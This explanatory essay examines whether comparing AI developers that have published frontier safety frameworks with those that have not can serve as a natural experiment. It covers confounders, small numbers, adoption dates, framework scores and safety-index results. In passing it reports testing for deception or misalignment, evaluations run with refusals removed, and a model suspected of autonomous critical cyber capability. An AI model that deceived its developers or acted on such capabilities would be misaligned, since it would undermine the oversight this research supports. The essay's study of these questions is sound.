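# Comparing AI Developers With and Without Safety Frameworks as a Natural Experiment

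## What is being compared, and what would make it a natural experiment?

A safety framework is a policy that an AI developer publishes for its own models. It lists the severe dangers the developer tests for, such as help with making biological weapons, and the steps the developer will take if a model proves dangerous. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first one that September. Twelve companies had one by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

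An adopter is a developer that has published its own safety framework, and a non-adopter is a developer of leading models that has not. A company that has only signed a joint pledge to write a framework is not yet an adopter. Comparing the two groups is meant to test whether the frameworks change anything. If adopters test their models more thoroughly and hold back dangerous releases more often, the frameworks may be the reason, or the firms that wrote them may have been more careful to begin with and might have done the same testing without one.

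### The parts of a framework

The dangers that frameworks most commonly cover are biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Google DeepMind's framework also covers harmful manipulation and misalignment, meaning a model that pursues aims its developer did not intend. Meta's covers only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks. Cohere's covers risks such as malware and discriminatory outputs, and METR finds no capability threshold in it.

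A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a model would need stronger protection. One of Anthropic's, in the version METR surveyed, is the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Developers find out whether a model has reached a threshold by running dangerous-capability evaluations. These have to draw out everything the model can do, because a less thorough test understates the danger. In seven of the twelve frameworks, the developer states an intention to test this way. If the model has reached a threshold, the developer strengthens its safeguards. Some protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) from theft, and others limit what users can get the model to do.

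The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls this an "if-then" structure and points out that it involves two separate judgements. The developer first asks whether the model could enable extreme harm without extra safeguards. If so, it asks whether the safeguards it has added make the model acceptable to release or train further. For example, OpenAI promises in its *Preparedness Framework* not to deploy very capable models until it has built safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

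Frameworks differ in who oversees these judgements. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group approves the account of how each kind of harm could occur. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request outside review of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers. All twelve frameworks address accountability, but only eight set conditions for halting development. A framework is thin if it has few thresholds, little detail or nobody with the power to enforce it, and there is no reason to expect a thin framework to have the same effect as a full one.

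OpenAI's handling of an unreleased model, Astra, in August 2026 is a good example of a threshold and the response to it. Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a goal. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reported that, after testing Astra, the company could not rule out that the model had reached this level. OpenAI then paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and set up monitoring across all the model's uses as an agent.

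### Would the firm have done it anyway?

Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a further step, a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (a late stage of training) on the models the company meant to deploy next. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI gave two reasons for slowing down: the finding about Astra, and a security incident involving its models and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra had no part in that incident. Right after it, OpenAI had already paused some research work that could run code or reach the internet, and no threshold finding prompted that step. The case for crediting the framework is therefore much weaker for the training pause than for the extra monitoring of Astra, which followed directly from the finding of 7 August.

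The causal question is therefore whether Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind would have behaved differently without a safety framework, and whether a firm that lacks one would behave differently with one. Nobody observed the counterfactual, which is what the same developer would have done if its framework status had been different.

*Natural Experiments* (Titiunik, 2020) sets out the notation statisticians use for this comparison, which gives each firm two potential outcomes. Let $Y_i(1)$ be how firm $i$ behaves with a framework and $Y_i(0)$ how it behaves without one. The effect of the framework on that firm is $Y_i(1) - Y_i(0)$. We can observe only $Y_i(1)$ for an adopter and only $Y_i(0)$ for a non-adopter, so we can't calculate the effect for any single firm.

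Suppose an adopter tests each model for six weeks before release and would have tested for five without a framework. A non-adopter tests for one week and would test for three with a framework. The framework adds one week of testing at the adopter and would add two at the non-adopter. An outsider sees only the six weeks and the one week, and the five-week difference matches neither effect.

The rest of such a gap usually comes from a confounder, something that influences both whether a firm adopts a framework and how it behaves. For example, companies can choose between two methods of writing down the value of their equipment, and an accounting researcher may want to know whether the method changes how much they invest. The textbook chapter *Natural experiments* explains that anything that affects both the choice of method and investment will distort the comparison. A company's growth could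 easily affect both. Among AI developers, the obvious possible confounder is safety culture, meaning the beliefs, habits and priorities about safety that a firm has apart from any written policy.

### What Snow had

In a natural experiment, events outside the researcher's control divide subjects into groups almost as a lottery would. Occasionally the lottery is real, as when Texas state senators drew slips of paper from a bowl to learn whether they would serve two years or four. Titiunik used that draw to study how term length affects senators' work. More often there is no lottery, and the researcher has to argue that the division was "as-if random". The political scientist Thad Dunning treats as-if randomness as the hallmark of the method. Crasnow (2015), in *Natural Experiments and Pluralism in Political Science*, takes it to mean that nobody sorted the subjects by a criterion that might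 itself affect the outcome. Dunning also asks whether the causal and statistical model is credible, and whether what varied is relevant to the question people care about.

The classic natural experiment comes from Victorian London. Two water companies, the Lambeth and the Southwark and Vauxhall, had laid pipes down the same streets and often supplied neighbouring houses. In the cholera epidemic of 1849, both drew filthy water from the Thames. In 1852 the Lambeth Company moved its works upstream, beyond the reach of London's sewage, while its rival did not move. When cholera returned, the physician John Snow saw that some 300,000 people of every rank fell into two groups "without their choice, and, in most cases, without their knowledge" (*On the Mode of Communication of Cholera*, 1855).

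Snow traced the water supply of the houses where people had died. In the first four weeks of the 1854 epidemic, he counted 286 deaths in the 40,046 houses supplied by the Southwark and Vauxhall company (71 per 10,000 houses) and 14 in the 26,107 houses supplied by the Lambeth company (5 per 10,000).

The phrase "without their choice" needs qualifying, because Snow himself noted that owners or occupiers had picked their company years earlier, when the two were competing for customers. This does little harm to the comparison. They picked before the Lambeth moved, when both companies' water was about equally bad, so the clean water of 1854 was not one of their reasons. The case can therefore hold even if people chose, provided that the choice had nothing to do with the later difference and the two groups were alike beforehand.

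Crasnow describes a study by Susan Hyde of whether international observers reduced fraud in Armenia's 2003 election. Hyde compared polling stations within Armenia rather than countries that do and don't invite observers, because such countries differ in too many other ways. To check that the stations were comparable, she interviewed the people who had sent the observers about how they assigned them, and confirmed that stations with observers in the second round had voted like the others in the first. Comparing AI developers with and without safety frameworks closely resembles the comparison of countries that she rejected.

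Titiunik disagrees with Dunning's standard. She argues that a natural experiment differs in kind from a randomised one, because nobody knows each subject's chance of landing in either group, whereas the researcher in a real lottery does. She prefers to require that an external factor, which the researcher neither designed nor controls, decide who gets the treatment. Adoption by AI developers fails both standards, so the dispute matters less here. Dunning warns in *Natural Experiments in the Social Sciences* (2012) that people stretch the label to cover studies without the method's hallmarks. Calling a bare comparison of adopters with non-adopters a natural experiment would stretch it in this way.

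### The lottery nobody has run

In the ideal trial, a regulator with power over every leading developer would write one standard framework and choose firms at random to adopt it. The other firms would have to operate without one. Before choosing, the regulator would decide what to measure, such as whether each firm runs dangerous-capability evaluations before release and whether it ever delays a model because of the results. Because a firm's safety culture would not affect whether it adopted the framework, any difference between the groups larger than chance would produce could be attributed to the framework.

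Regulators have assigned rules to companies at random, but random assignment does not stop researchers from searching through outcomes afterwards for an effect. From 2005 to 2007 the US Securities and Exchange Commission removed restrictions on short selling (betting that a share price will fall) from a randomly chosen third of the companies in the Russell 3000 share index. Desai, Litvak and colleagues (2023), in *The SEC's Short-Sale Experiment*, report that early studies found modest effects on trading and none on returns or volatility. Later researchers credited the experiment with a wide range of indirect effects, mostly without checking how the rule could have produced them.

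Even the ideal trial would measure the effect of a mandate, which may well differ from the effect of a voluntary promise. A regulator could compel a firm to publish a framework without making its managers take it seriously. The chapter on accounting research gives the similar example of face masks, which an experimenter can hand out at random but people decide whether to wear. Staff and customers can also learn something about a firm's intentions when it volunteers a framework, but not when it publishes one because it was randomly assigned to do so.

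The real industry departs from this design in three ways: firms choose, firms are few, and firms watch one another.

The biggest problem with treating this comparison as a natural experiment is that developers choose their own frameworks. No outside event imposed a framework on Anthropic or OpenAI in 2023. Each company decided whether to write one, when, and how strict to make it, and a firm's willingness to restrict itself also affects how carefully it behaves afterwards. The executives who approve a safety framework know what they are choosing, unlike Snow's householders, who had no idea they were choosing between clean water and sewage.

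The small number of AI developers would weaken the comparison even if a fair lottery decided which ones adopted frameworks. The short-sale trial had roughly a thousand companies in the treated group. Suppose six AI developers entered a lottery and three had to adopt. There are only 20 ways to pick three firms from six, so even if frameworks had no effect, the adopters would be the three most careful firms one time in 20. If three of the six had a strong safety culture, the lottery would put all three in the same group one time in ten. Such chance differences even out over hundreds of firms, but with six they can determine the result.

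Rivalry would remain a problem no matter how many firms there were. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI, in its revised framework, would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a competitor had already released a similar one. Anthropic's framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has an appendix headed "Commitments Related to Competitors". One of the people who led its 2026 revision wrote in the forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it had been too easy to get the impression that Anthropic was binding itself to pause whatever others did. According to the Frontier Model Forum, fixed standards could put a developer at a commercial disadvantage if its rivals proceed with weaker safeguards.

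A spillover, where one firm's framework affects another firm's behaviour, undermines both the notation and the measurement. Two potential outcomes per firm are enough only if each firm's behaviour depends on its own status alone. If it depends on every firm's status, six firms have 64 possible combinations of adoption, and each firm has a potential outcome for each combination. Snow met a mild form of this problem when the ratio of death rates between the two companies' houses fell from fourteen to between eight and nine over the first seven weeks of the epidemic. He attributed the fall to the disease spreading among Lambeth customers by its other usual routes as the epidemic advanced. If non-adopters copy the adopters' tests, the gap between the groups will shrink in the same way, and frameworks could appear ineffective because they had worked on non-adopters as well as adopters.

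### Who needs the answer

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI risk management is still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to write some practices into law. It describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers: acting too early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave the public exposed. Legislators in California, New York and the European Union have not waited, and the companies' frameworks served as a foundation for their laws, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI.

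Legislators mainly need to know how a framework would affect firms that don't have one. If adopters are safer mostly because of their safety culture, then forcing a careless firm to publish a framework will produce little more than a document, and the law should require specific tests and outside checks. If the framework itself changes conduct, by giving someone inside the firm the authority to stop a release, then requiring firms to adopt and follow one could improve safety considerably.

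Employees, customers and governments that are willing to leave matters to the companies need to know the effect on adopters instead, especially whether a framework still restrains a company once it conflicts with the company's other interests. Anthropic revised its framework in 2026. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the change broke promises many people had relied on for important decisions, though he expected the new policy to have some influence on what the company does. GovAI thought it better, on balance, for the company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it would not follow in practice. Both accept that a firm can rewrite a voluntary framework when it becomes burdensome, so people who rely on one are relying partly on the culture of the firm that wrote it.

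## Which developers have adopted a framework, and how fully?

Which developers count as adopters depends on the date of the comparison. Anthropic published its safety framework in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. Meta published one in February 2025. xAI released a draft in the same month and a final version in August 2025. In June 2026, four other well-known developers still had none: Mistral in France, and Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) in China.

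DeepSeek has since changed groups. On 3 December 2026 it posted a policy on severe risks, as Yicai Global reported in *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026). The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In each area, DeepSeek assigns an unreleased model to one of three tiers by comparing it with models that already exist:

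- **L1:** The model is weaker than the strongest model whose weights anyone can download. DeepSeek may release its weights once it passes a safety assessment.
- **L2:** The model matches or beats the strongest open-weight model but falls short of the best models that companies keep behind their own websites and programming interfaces. It needs further analysis, safeguards and the approval of a new AI Technology Ethics Committee.
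- **L3:** The model matches or beats those best models too. DeepSeek may release the weights only if it has documented a sufficient margin between the remaining risk and its "red lines".

TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that if DeepSeek may release a model openly, it also tests the model without the safeguards that protect its own service, because people who download the weights can run the model without them.

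This counts as a safety framework here, though it is looser than it first looks. The tiers are relative, so when a rival releases a stronger open-weight model, a given level of hacking ability can drop from L2 to L1 without becoming any less dangerous. L1 still requires the safety assessment but not the committee's approval. The committee has at least seven members from DeepSeek's own teams, including product and operations, and outside experts join only when DeepSeek thinks it necessary. The adoption date matters more for the comparison than these details, because nearly everything known about DeepSeek's conduct comes from the period before December 2026, when it was a non-adopter.

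Moonshot, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi models, has taken a step towards a framework. When it introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it said it had filtered cyber-related data out of the model's training and aimed "not to release open weights that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). This falls short of a framework because it is a stated aim about one danger, made at the launch of one model. Moonshot does not appear to have published anything fuller, and neither do Alibaba, Mistral or Z.ai.

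| Developer | Signed the Seoul commitments | First published framework |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | May 2024 | September 2023 |
| OpenAI | May 2024 | December 2023 |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 (as Google) | May 2024 |
| Meta | May 2024 | February 2025 |
| xAI | May 2024 | Draft February 2025, final August 2025 |
| DeepSeek | No | December 2026 |
| Mistral | May 2024 | None known |
| Z.ai | May 2024 (as Zhipu AI) | None known |
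| Alibaba | No | None known |
| Moonshot | No | None known |

### Signing, publishing, carrying out and being bound

The two date columns do not match because a company can pledge to write a framework and never write it. A company can also publish a framework without implementing it, or implement one when no law requires it to.

The British and South Korean governments announced the pledge, called the Frontier AI Safety Commitments or Seoul commitments, at a summit in May 2024. The text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists sixteen organisations. Each promised to publish a framework setting out the thresholds at which it would consider a risk intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them. Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* adds that the companies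 agreed to release the details of their thresholds before a follow-up summit in France in early 2025. Four more companies signed just before that summit, bringing the total to twenty. MLex (2025) named them as Nvidia, the American start-up Magic, and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI. Their addition on 7 February 2025 is the latest change noted on the UK government's page *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

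All twelve companies in METR's December 2025 count of published frameworks had signed, but the other eight signatories had not published one. METR's list *Frontier AI Safety Policies* names six of them as having yet to publish: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and Zhipu AI. It treats IBM and Samsung separately. IBM summarised its existing governance practices, without a framework for severe risks, and Samsung published a safety framework for its on-device AI. Treating a signature as proof of adoption would therefore misclassify eight of the twenty signatories, including all three Chinese ones.

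The Seoul pledge seems, at most, to have sped up publication by firms that were already willing to write a framework or had more to lose by missing the deadline. It cannot have caused Anthropic and OpenAI to publish, because their frameworks came out months before the summit. It more plausibly prompted Meta and xAI, since Meta's framework and xAI's draft both appeared in February 2025, just as the deadline arrived. But Mistral and Zhipu signed on the same day as Meta and xAI, faced the same deadline and published nothing, while DeepSeek published without having signed.

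Whether a company carries out what it has published is much harder to establish. For *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), the Future of Life Institute asked each AI company it surveyed to choose between having no official framework yet, having published one with "implementation in progress", and having published one and substantially implemented it. Magic is an example of the middle case, because it published its framework before it had the tests that the framework depends on. The policy, as METR quotes it, names four dangers and commits Magic to developing detailed evaluations for them before it deploys frontier coding models.

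Companies report on themselves in such a survey, and outsiders tend to learn about implementation when it visibly fails, as when xAI released Grok 4 without the evaluation report it had promised. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, raises the same doubt about DeepSeek, the newest adopter. Liu writes that it remains to be seen whether companies will strictly carry out the safety promises they set for themselves, particularly where safety conflicts with commercial interests.

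The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, requires signatories to give the EU's AI Office a framework. Mistral has signed the Code, xAI has signed only its safety and security chapter, and Meta has declined to sign, according to the article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki. Meta therefore has no duty under the Code, although it has a public framework. Mistral counts as a non-adopter because it has no public framework, but it has a duty under the Code and may well have a private document that serves much the same purpose. If it does, a comparison that treats Mistral as a firm without a framework will understate any effect frameworks have.

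### How much is in the twelve frameworks?

A yes-or-no measure of adoption would put Anthropic and Cohere in the same group. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation SaferAI, is the most detailed attempt to grade the frameworks. It scores all twelve on 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall under four headings: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance.

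Each criterion has a checklist. One checklist covers whether the framework states the most risk the company will accept in each area, for example as economic damage from cyberattacks or deaths from a biological weapon. A framework that never mentions the subject scores 0%, and one that only acknowledges it scores 10%. The remaining steps are 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% and 100%. Firm commitments ("we will") score higher than discretionary ones ("we may consider"). One researcher did the initial scoring for three of the headings and another did it for governance. Two more then checked all 780 scores for consistency. The overall score is the average of the four headings. xAI, for example, scored 16% overall, from 22% for identifying risks, 21% for analysis, 5% for treatment and 16% for governance.

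METR instead recorded which of nine common elements each framework contains for the same twelve companies. These elements include capability thresholds, protection of model weights and conditions for halting deployment. Counting the elements for each company gives a second, cruder measure of how fully it has adopted a framework.

| Developer | SaferAI overall score | SaferAI governance score | METR elements present (of 9) |
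|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 9 |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 9 |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 9 |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 9 |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 9 |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 9 |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 8 |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 6 |
| Nvidia | 16% | 23% | 5 |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 7 |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 5 |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 4 |

Six companies have all nine elements, but their SaferAI scores range from 18% to 34%. These six differ mostly in how firm and detailed their promises are, which a count of elements doesn't measure. Cohere ranks last on both measures.

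METR and Stelling et al. come closest to contradicting each other over xAI. METR includes xAI among the nine companies whose frameworks have capability thresholds, while Stelling et al. point out that xAI removed the specific capability thresholds in its draft from the final version. The final text, as METR quotes it, outlines quantitative thresholds that xAI "may utilize", so whether xAI counts as having thresholds depends on how much weight one gives to "may".

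All the SaferAI scores are low. The median is 18%, and a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would reach only 54%. The standard is deliberately demanding because the industries it comes from have had decades to develop their methods, so Anthropic's 34% doesn't mean that it does a third of what is needed. The scores are more useful for comparing companies, though G42's third place needs some caution because SaferAI helped write its framework.

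Independent oversight is almost absent from these frameworks. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk is 0%. Only Anthropic, with 75%, describes such a role in detail, while G42, Cohere and Microsoft mention something similar and get 25%. Seven of the twelve developers score 0% on internal audit. The frameworks also often leave unclear who makes the final decision or could veto it. Stelling and colleagues note that in other dangerous industries, such oversight helps stop commercial pressure from overriding safety. Most of these documents do not clearly give anybody the authority to stop a release, so evidence that they have little effect would not show that a framework with an independent risk officer and real auditing would also have little effect.

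### What a score for a document leaves out

The SaferAI scores measure what companies have written down, so a cautious company that publishes little can score below a careless one that writes well. Stelling and colleagues say that outsiders can't tell the two apart without independent auditing. The scores also don't reflect whether the promised measures are any good. A developer can earn full credit for having a threshold but set it so high that a dangerous model doesn't reach it, or promise an outside audit and then hire auditors who lack the expertise.

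Google DeepMind and Meta have similar ratings for their written frameworks, but Google DeepMind rates well ahead when more of their safety work is considered. SaferAI rates Meta slightly higher, at 21% to 20%, because Meta's framework describes threat scenarios and later monitoring more explicitly, while Google DeepMind's relies more on discretionary phrases. AI Lab Watch, which also considers safety research and the reports companies publish with their models, among other things, gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta only 5%. The ratings use different scales, so only the order of the companies is directly comparable. Someone who used the SaferAI scores as a measure of conduct would miss Google DeepMind's lead in broader safety work.

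It would also be circular. If the question is whether frameworks change behaviour, the fullness of a framework is part of the possible cause, so the evidence about behaviour has to come from somewhere else, such as which tests a company ran before a release. The scores can then help answer the finer question of whether companies with fuller frameworks behave better than companies with thin ones.

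Even as a description of the documents, a score goes out of date quickly. SaferAI graded version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025. METR's *Published company policies* lists five versions since then, beginning with version 3.0 in February 2026, which weakened Anthropic's earlier pledge to pause. A study that compared the 34% score with Anthropic's conduct in late 2026 would be using a score for a policy that no longer applied.

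### Where Meta and xAI belong

With so few developers, reclassifying one or two can change the result. Suppose a researcher rates nine developers' conduct out of ten. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each get 8, Meta and xAI each get 4, and the four companies that had no framework in June 2026 each get 2. The gap between adopters and non-adopters then depends on how the researcher classifies Meta and xAI, even though the ratings stay the same. If they count as adopters, the averages are 6.4 and 2, a gap of 4.4 points. If they count as non-adopters, because they adopted a framework late or wrote too little, the averages are 8 and about 2.7, a gap of 5.3. If the researcher leaves them out, the gap is 6.

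A researcher studying the effect of publishing any framework should count both Meta and xAI as adopters from the date each published. A researcher interested in full frameworks might prefer to exclude thin ones, but Meta's would be hard to exclude. It has all nine of METR's elements, and SaferAI scores it one point above Google DeepMind's, so any cut-off on the overall score that removes Meta also removes Google DeepMind. A cut-off of 30% would leave only Anthropic and OpenAI. There is a better case for calling xAI's framework thin. METR finds that it has no conditions for halting development, no stated intention to draw out a model's full capabilities in testing, and no schedule for evaluations.

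The rule for sorting companies must refer only to the framework document and its date, and the researcher should fix it before looking at the outcomes. A company that adopts a framework and then ignores it still counts as an adopter. If every adopter that behaved badly were moved to the other group, adopters would look careful whether or not frameworks had any effect.

It is unclear when xAI should count as having adopted a framework. The company released Grok 4 in July 2025, after publishing a draft framework but before the final one. Whether Grok 4 counts as an adopter's model therefore depends on which version marks adoption. xAI did make the draft public, but calling it a draft implies that the company had not yet settled on its promises. It is safer to report the comparison both ways.

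### The end of voluntary adoption in the United States

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) has required large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework since January 2026, according to the text METR reproduces. A company that breaks its own framework faces fines of up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues observe that what counts as a violation is still legally unclear.

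California's law largely lets developers decide what their frameworks contain. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while giving public bodies the power to check their claims. As it implements the law, California still has to decide, among other things, how detailed the frameworks should be. New York and Illinois have followed with similar schemes.

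Before the law, American companies could choose whether to publish a framework, so the choice revealed something about the company. This made the framework's own effect harder to isolate, but some large American developers, including Meta and xAI, went without one for a time, which allowed comparisons within a single country. Now large American developers have to publish one whether or not their managers care about safety. The only developers in the first table still without a framework are in China or France. A comparison made in 2026 therefore sets mostly American adopters against foreign non-adopters, and any gap could come from differences in law, funding or how openly they release model weights.

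Developers were under legal pressure before SB 53 took effect on 1 January, because it passed in the autumn of 2025 and gave them months to prepare. Anthropic published a second document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, that December, and Stelling and colleagues judged the older voluntary policy to be the more comprehensive of the two. The pressure on xAI may have begun earlier. The EU published the final version of its Code in July 2025, xAI signed the safety chapter, and its final framework appeared in August. xAI is therefore a poor example of a company that adopted a framework purely by choice, though the order of events doesn't prove that it wrote the framework for regulators. American developers were free of such legal pressure from roughly September 2023 to the middle of 2025, so Meta and xAI were voluntary adopters for only a few months each.

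The law may also change what companies write. A company that can be fined for breaking a promise has a reason to make fewer promises, or to write "may" instead of "will". The fines are small for businesses of this size, and the reputational damage from an official finding could matter more. A 2026 framework that is vaguer than its predecessor could therefore reflect legal advice as easily as a weaker safety culture, and a precise one could reflect pressure from California's regulators.

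## How different are the safety practices of the two groups?

Adopters do much better than non-adopters in the broadest comparison of AI developers' safety practices, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Their lead is largest in the pre-release testing that companies report. It is smaller in tests of how released models behave, and on one benchmark it is due entirely to one non-adopter's poor result.

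### How the Index works

The Future of Life Institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. The Summer 2026 edition of its Index covers nine developers and uses evidence up to 3 June 2026. Five were adopters on that date: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The non-adopters were Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, Mistral and DeepSeek. DeepSeek had not yet published its policy.

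The Institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators, such as whether a company lets outsiders test a model before release. Most of the evidence came from public documents, including system cards (the reports that companies publish alongside new models). The staff also sent each company a 35-question survey, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered.

The indicators fall into six domains. Risk Assessment covers the tests a company has run on its current flagship model, and Current Harms covers how its models behave and what damage they have done. The other four are Safety Frameworks, Existential Safety (plans for controlling far more capable systems), Governance and Accountability, and Information Sharing.

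Seven outside experts in machine learning and AI governance graded the companies, though not every expert graded every domain. Each reviewer gave a company one letter grade per domain and decided how to weight the domain's indicators. In Risk Assessment, a company earns an A for comprehensive evaluations with independent review, a C for partial assessments with little outside input, and an F if it has no credible assessment. The Institute converted the letters to numbers, with 4.0 for an A, 2.0 for a C and 0 for an F. It averaged the reviewers' numbers within each domain, then averaged the six domains to get an overall score.

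This method leaves a lot to the reviewers' judgement. The grading sheets named the companies, so a reviewer's general opinion of a company could affect its grades. The Institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how far the reviewers disagreed. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that several panel members share serious concerns about advanced AI. The gap between the groups would widen if the panel graded companies more generously because their leaders talk about catastrophic risk, but it would change little if the panel was strict with every company.

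### The gap in overall scores

The table sets the summer scores beside those in the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025).

| Developer | Group | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Adopter | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | Adopter | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | Adopter | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | Late adopter | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| xAI | Late adopter | 1.17 | 0.65 |
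| Z.ai | Non-adopter | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | Non-adopter | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek | Non-adopter | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Non-adopter | Not included | 0.33 |

In summer 2026, the five adopters averaged 1.78 and the four non-adopters 0.64. The gap was 1.15 before rounding, or slightly more than a full letter grade. But Anthropic scored 2.01 points more than xAI, so the spread among adopters was much wider than the gap between the groups. xAI scored below two companies that had no framework.

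Most of the gap comes from the three companies that had published frameworks by May 2024, which averaged 2.32. Meta and xAI averaged 0.99, only 0.35 above the non-adopters. Adopters lead by 1.15 if Meta and xAI count as adopters, 1.56 if they count as non-adopters, and 1.68 if the comparison leaves them out.

The gap also grew from 0.83 to 1.04 among the eight companies in both editions, mainly because the non-adopters' average fell by 0.30 while the adopters' fell by 0.08. This doesn't show that frameworks are gradually taking effect. In Risk Assessment, Z.ai fell from D+ to F, DeepSeek and Alibaba fell from D to F, and Anthropic and OpenAI fell from B to C+. Either the companies tested their newest models less well than their previous ones or the reviewers became stricter, and it isn't possible to tell which from the published grades. The panel also gained a new member between the two editions.

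### A large gap in testing, a small one in harms

Converting each domain's letter grades back into numbers gives a rough measure of where the two groups differ. It is rough because the conversion counts every F as zero, even though the underlying score can be higher. For example, xAI's overall score of 0.65 is an F.

| Domain | Adopters' mean | Non-adopters' mean | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 1.78 | 0.00 | 1.78 |
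| Safety Frameworks | 1.94 | 0.35 | 1.59 |
| Governance and Accountability | 1.60 | 0.18 | 1.42 |
| Information Sharing | 2.20 | 0.85 | 1.35 |
| Existential Safety | 0.72 | 0.00 | 0.72 |
| Current Harms | 1.48 | 1.02 | 0.46 |

Risk Assessment divides the groups perfectly. Every non-adopter got an F, and every adopter got something better, even if xAI managed only a D-.

The two groups' grades overlap in Current Harms. Z.ai and Alibaba both got a C-, ahead of Meta with a D- and xAI with an F. Reviewers thought Alibaba's benchmark results were better than expected. They marked xAI down because people had used its Grok model to make sexualised images of real people, including children. One reviewer cited a $375 million verdict against Meta over child safety.

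These grades are hard to interpret because the domain combines very different things. Besides benchmarks, it covers privacy, watermarks, military work, past incidents and whether users can remove a model's safeguards by training it further. Some of these depend little on a company's own choices. For example, China requires AI companies to label generated content, so the Institute credits all three Chinese developers with watermarking in its evidence sheet. It found none at Anthropic or xAI.

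### What adopters report doing

The counts below cover practices behind the Risk Assessment grades. They come from the evidence that the Future of Life Institute gave its reviewers about each company's flagship model at the time, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek's V4.

| Practice | Adopters | Non-adopters |
|---|---|---|
| Reports tests for help with biological or chemical weapons | 5 of 5 | 0 of 4 |
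| Reports tests for dangerous cyberattack skills | 5 of 5 | 0 of 4 |
| Reports tests for deception or misalignment | 5 of 5 | 0 of 4 |
| Reports tests for the ability to automate AI research | 4 of 5 | 0 of 4 |
| Names outside testers who examined the model before release | 4 of 5 | 0 of 4 |
| Runs a bug bounty that includes its AI products | 5 of 5 | 0 of 4 |
| Reports a controlled trial of whether this model helps people cause harm | 0 of 5 | 0 of 4 |
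| Commissions an independent review of its own evaluations | 0 of 5 | 0 of 4 |

xAI accounts for both of the fours in the adopters' column. The tests also vary in depth. For biological and chemical risks, Anthropic had nine biology experts and two chemistry experts probe Opus 4.7. It also tested whether the model could help someone get past the screening that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders. OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 350 unpublished questions on solving problems in virology experiments, and compared its answers to 108 questions about laboratory protocols with those of 19 people with doctorates. xAI reported tests of general knowledge, faulty protocols, scientific papers, gene cloning and chemistry. It assigned the model no risk level at the end.

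A dangerous-capability evaluation also needs to work around a model's refusals. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI reported testing versions of their models with refusals reduced or removed. Google DeepMind let its model reason for longer and gave it tools in some tests. The non-adopters reported nothing on this point.

Anthropic and Z.ai have both used CyberGym, which measures how well a model can find or reproduce security flaws in real software. Anthropic ran it on Opus 4.7 as part of its assessment of cyber risk. Z.ai ran it on GLM-5 and published the score, 43.2%, only to show how capable the model was. The score could have informed a risk assessment, but Z.ai apparently did not use it in one.

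#### Outside testers

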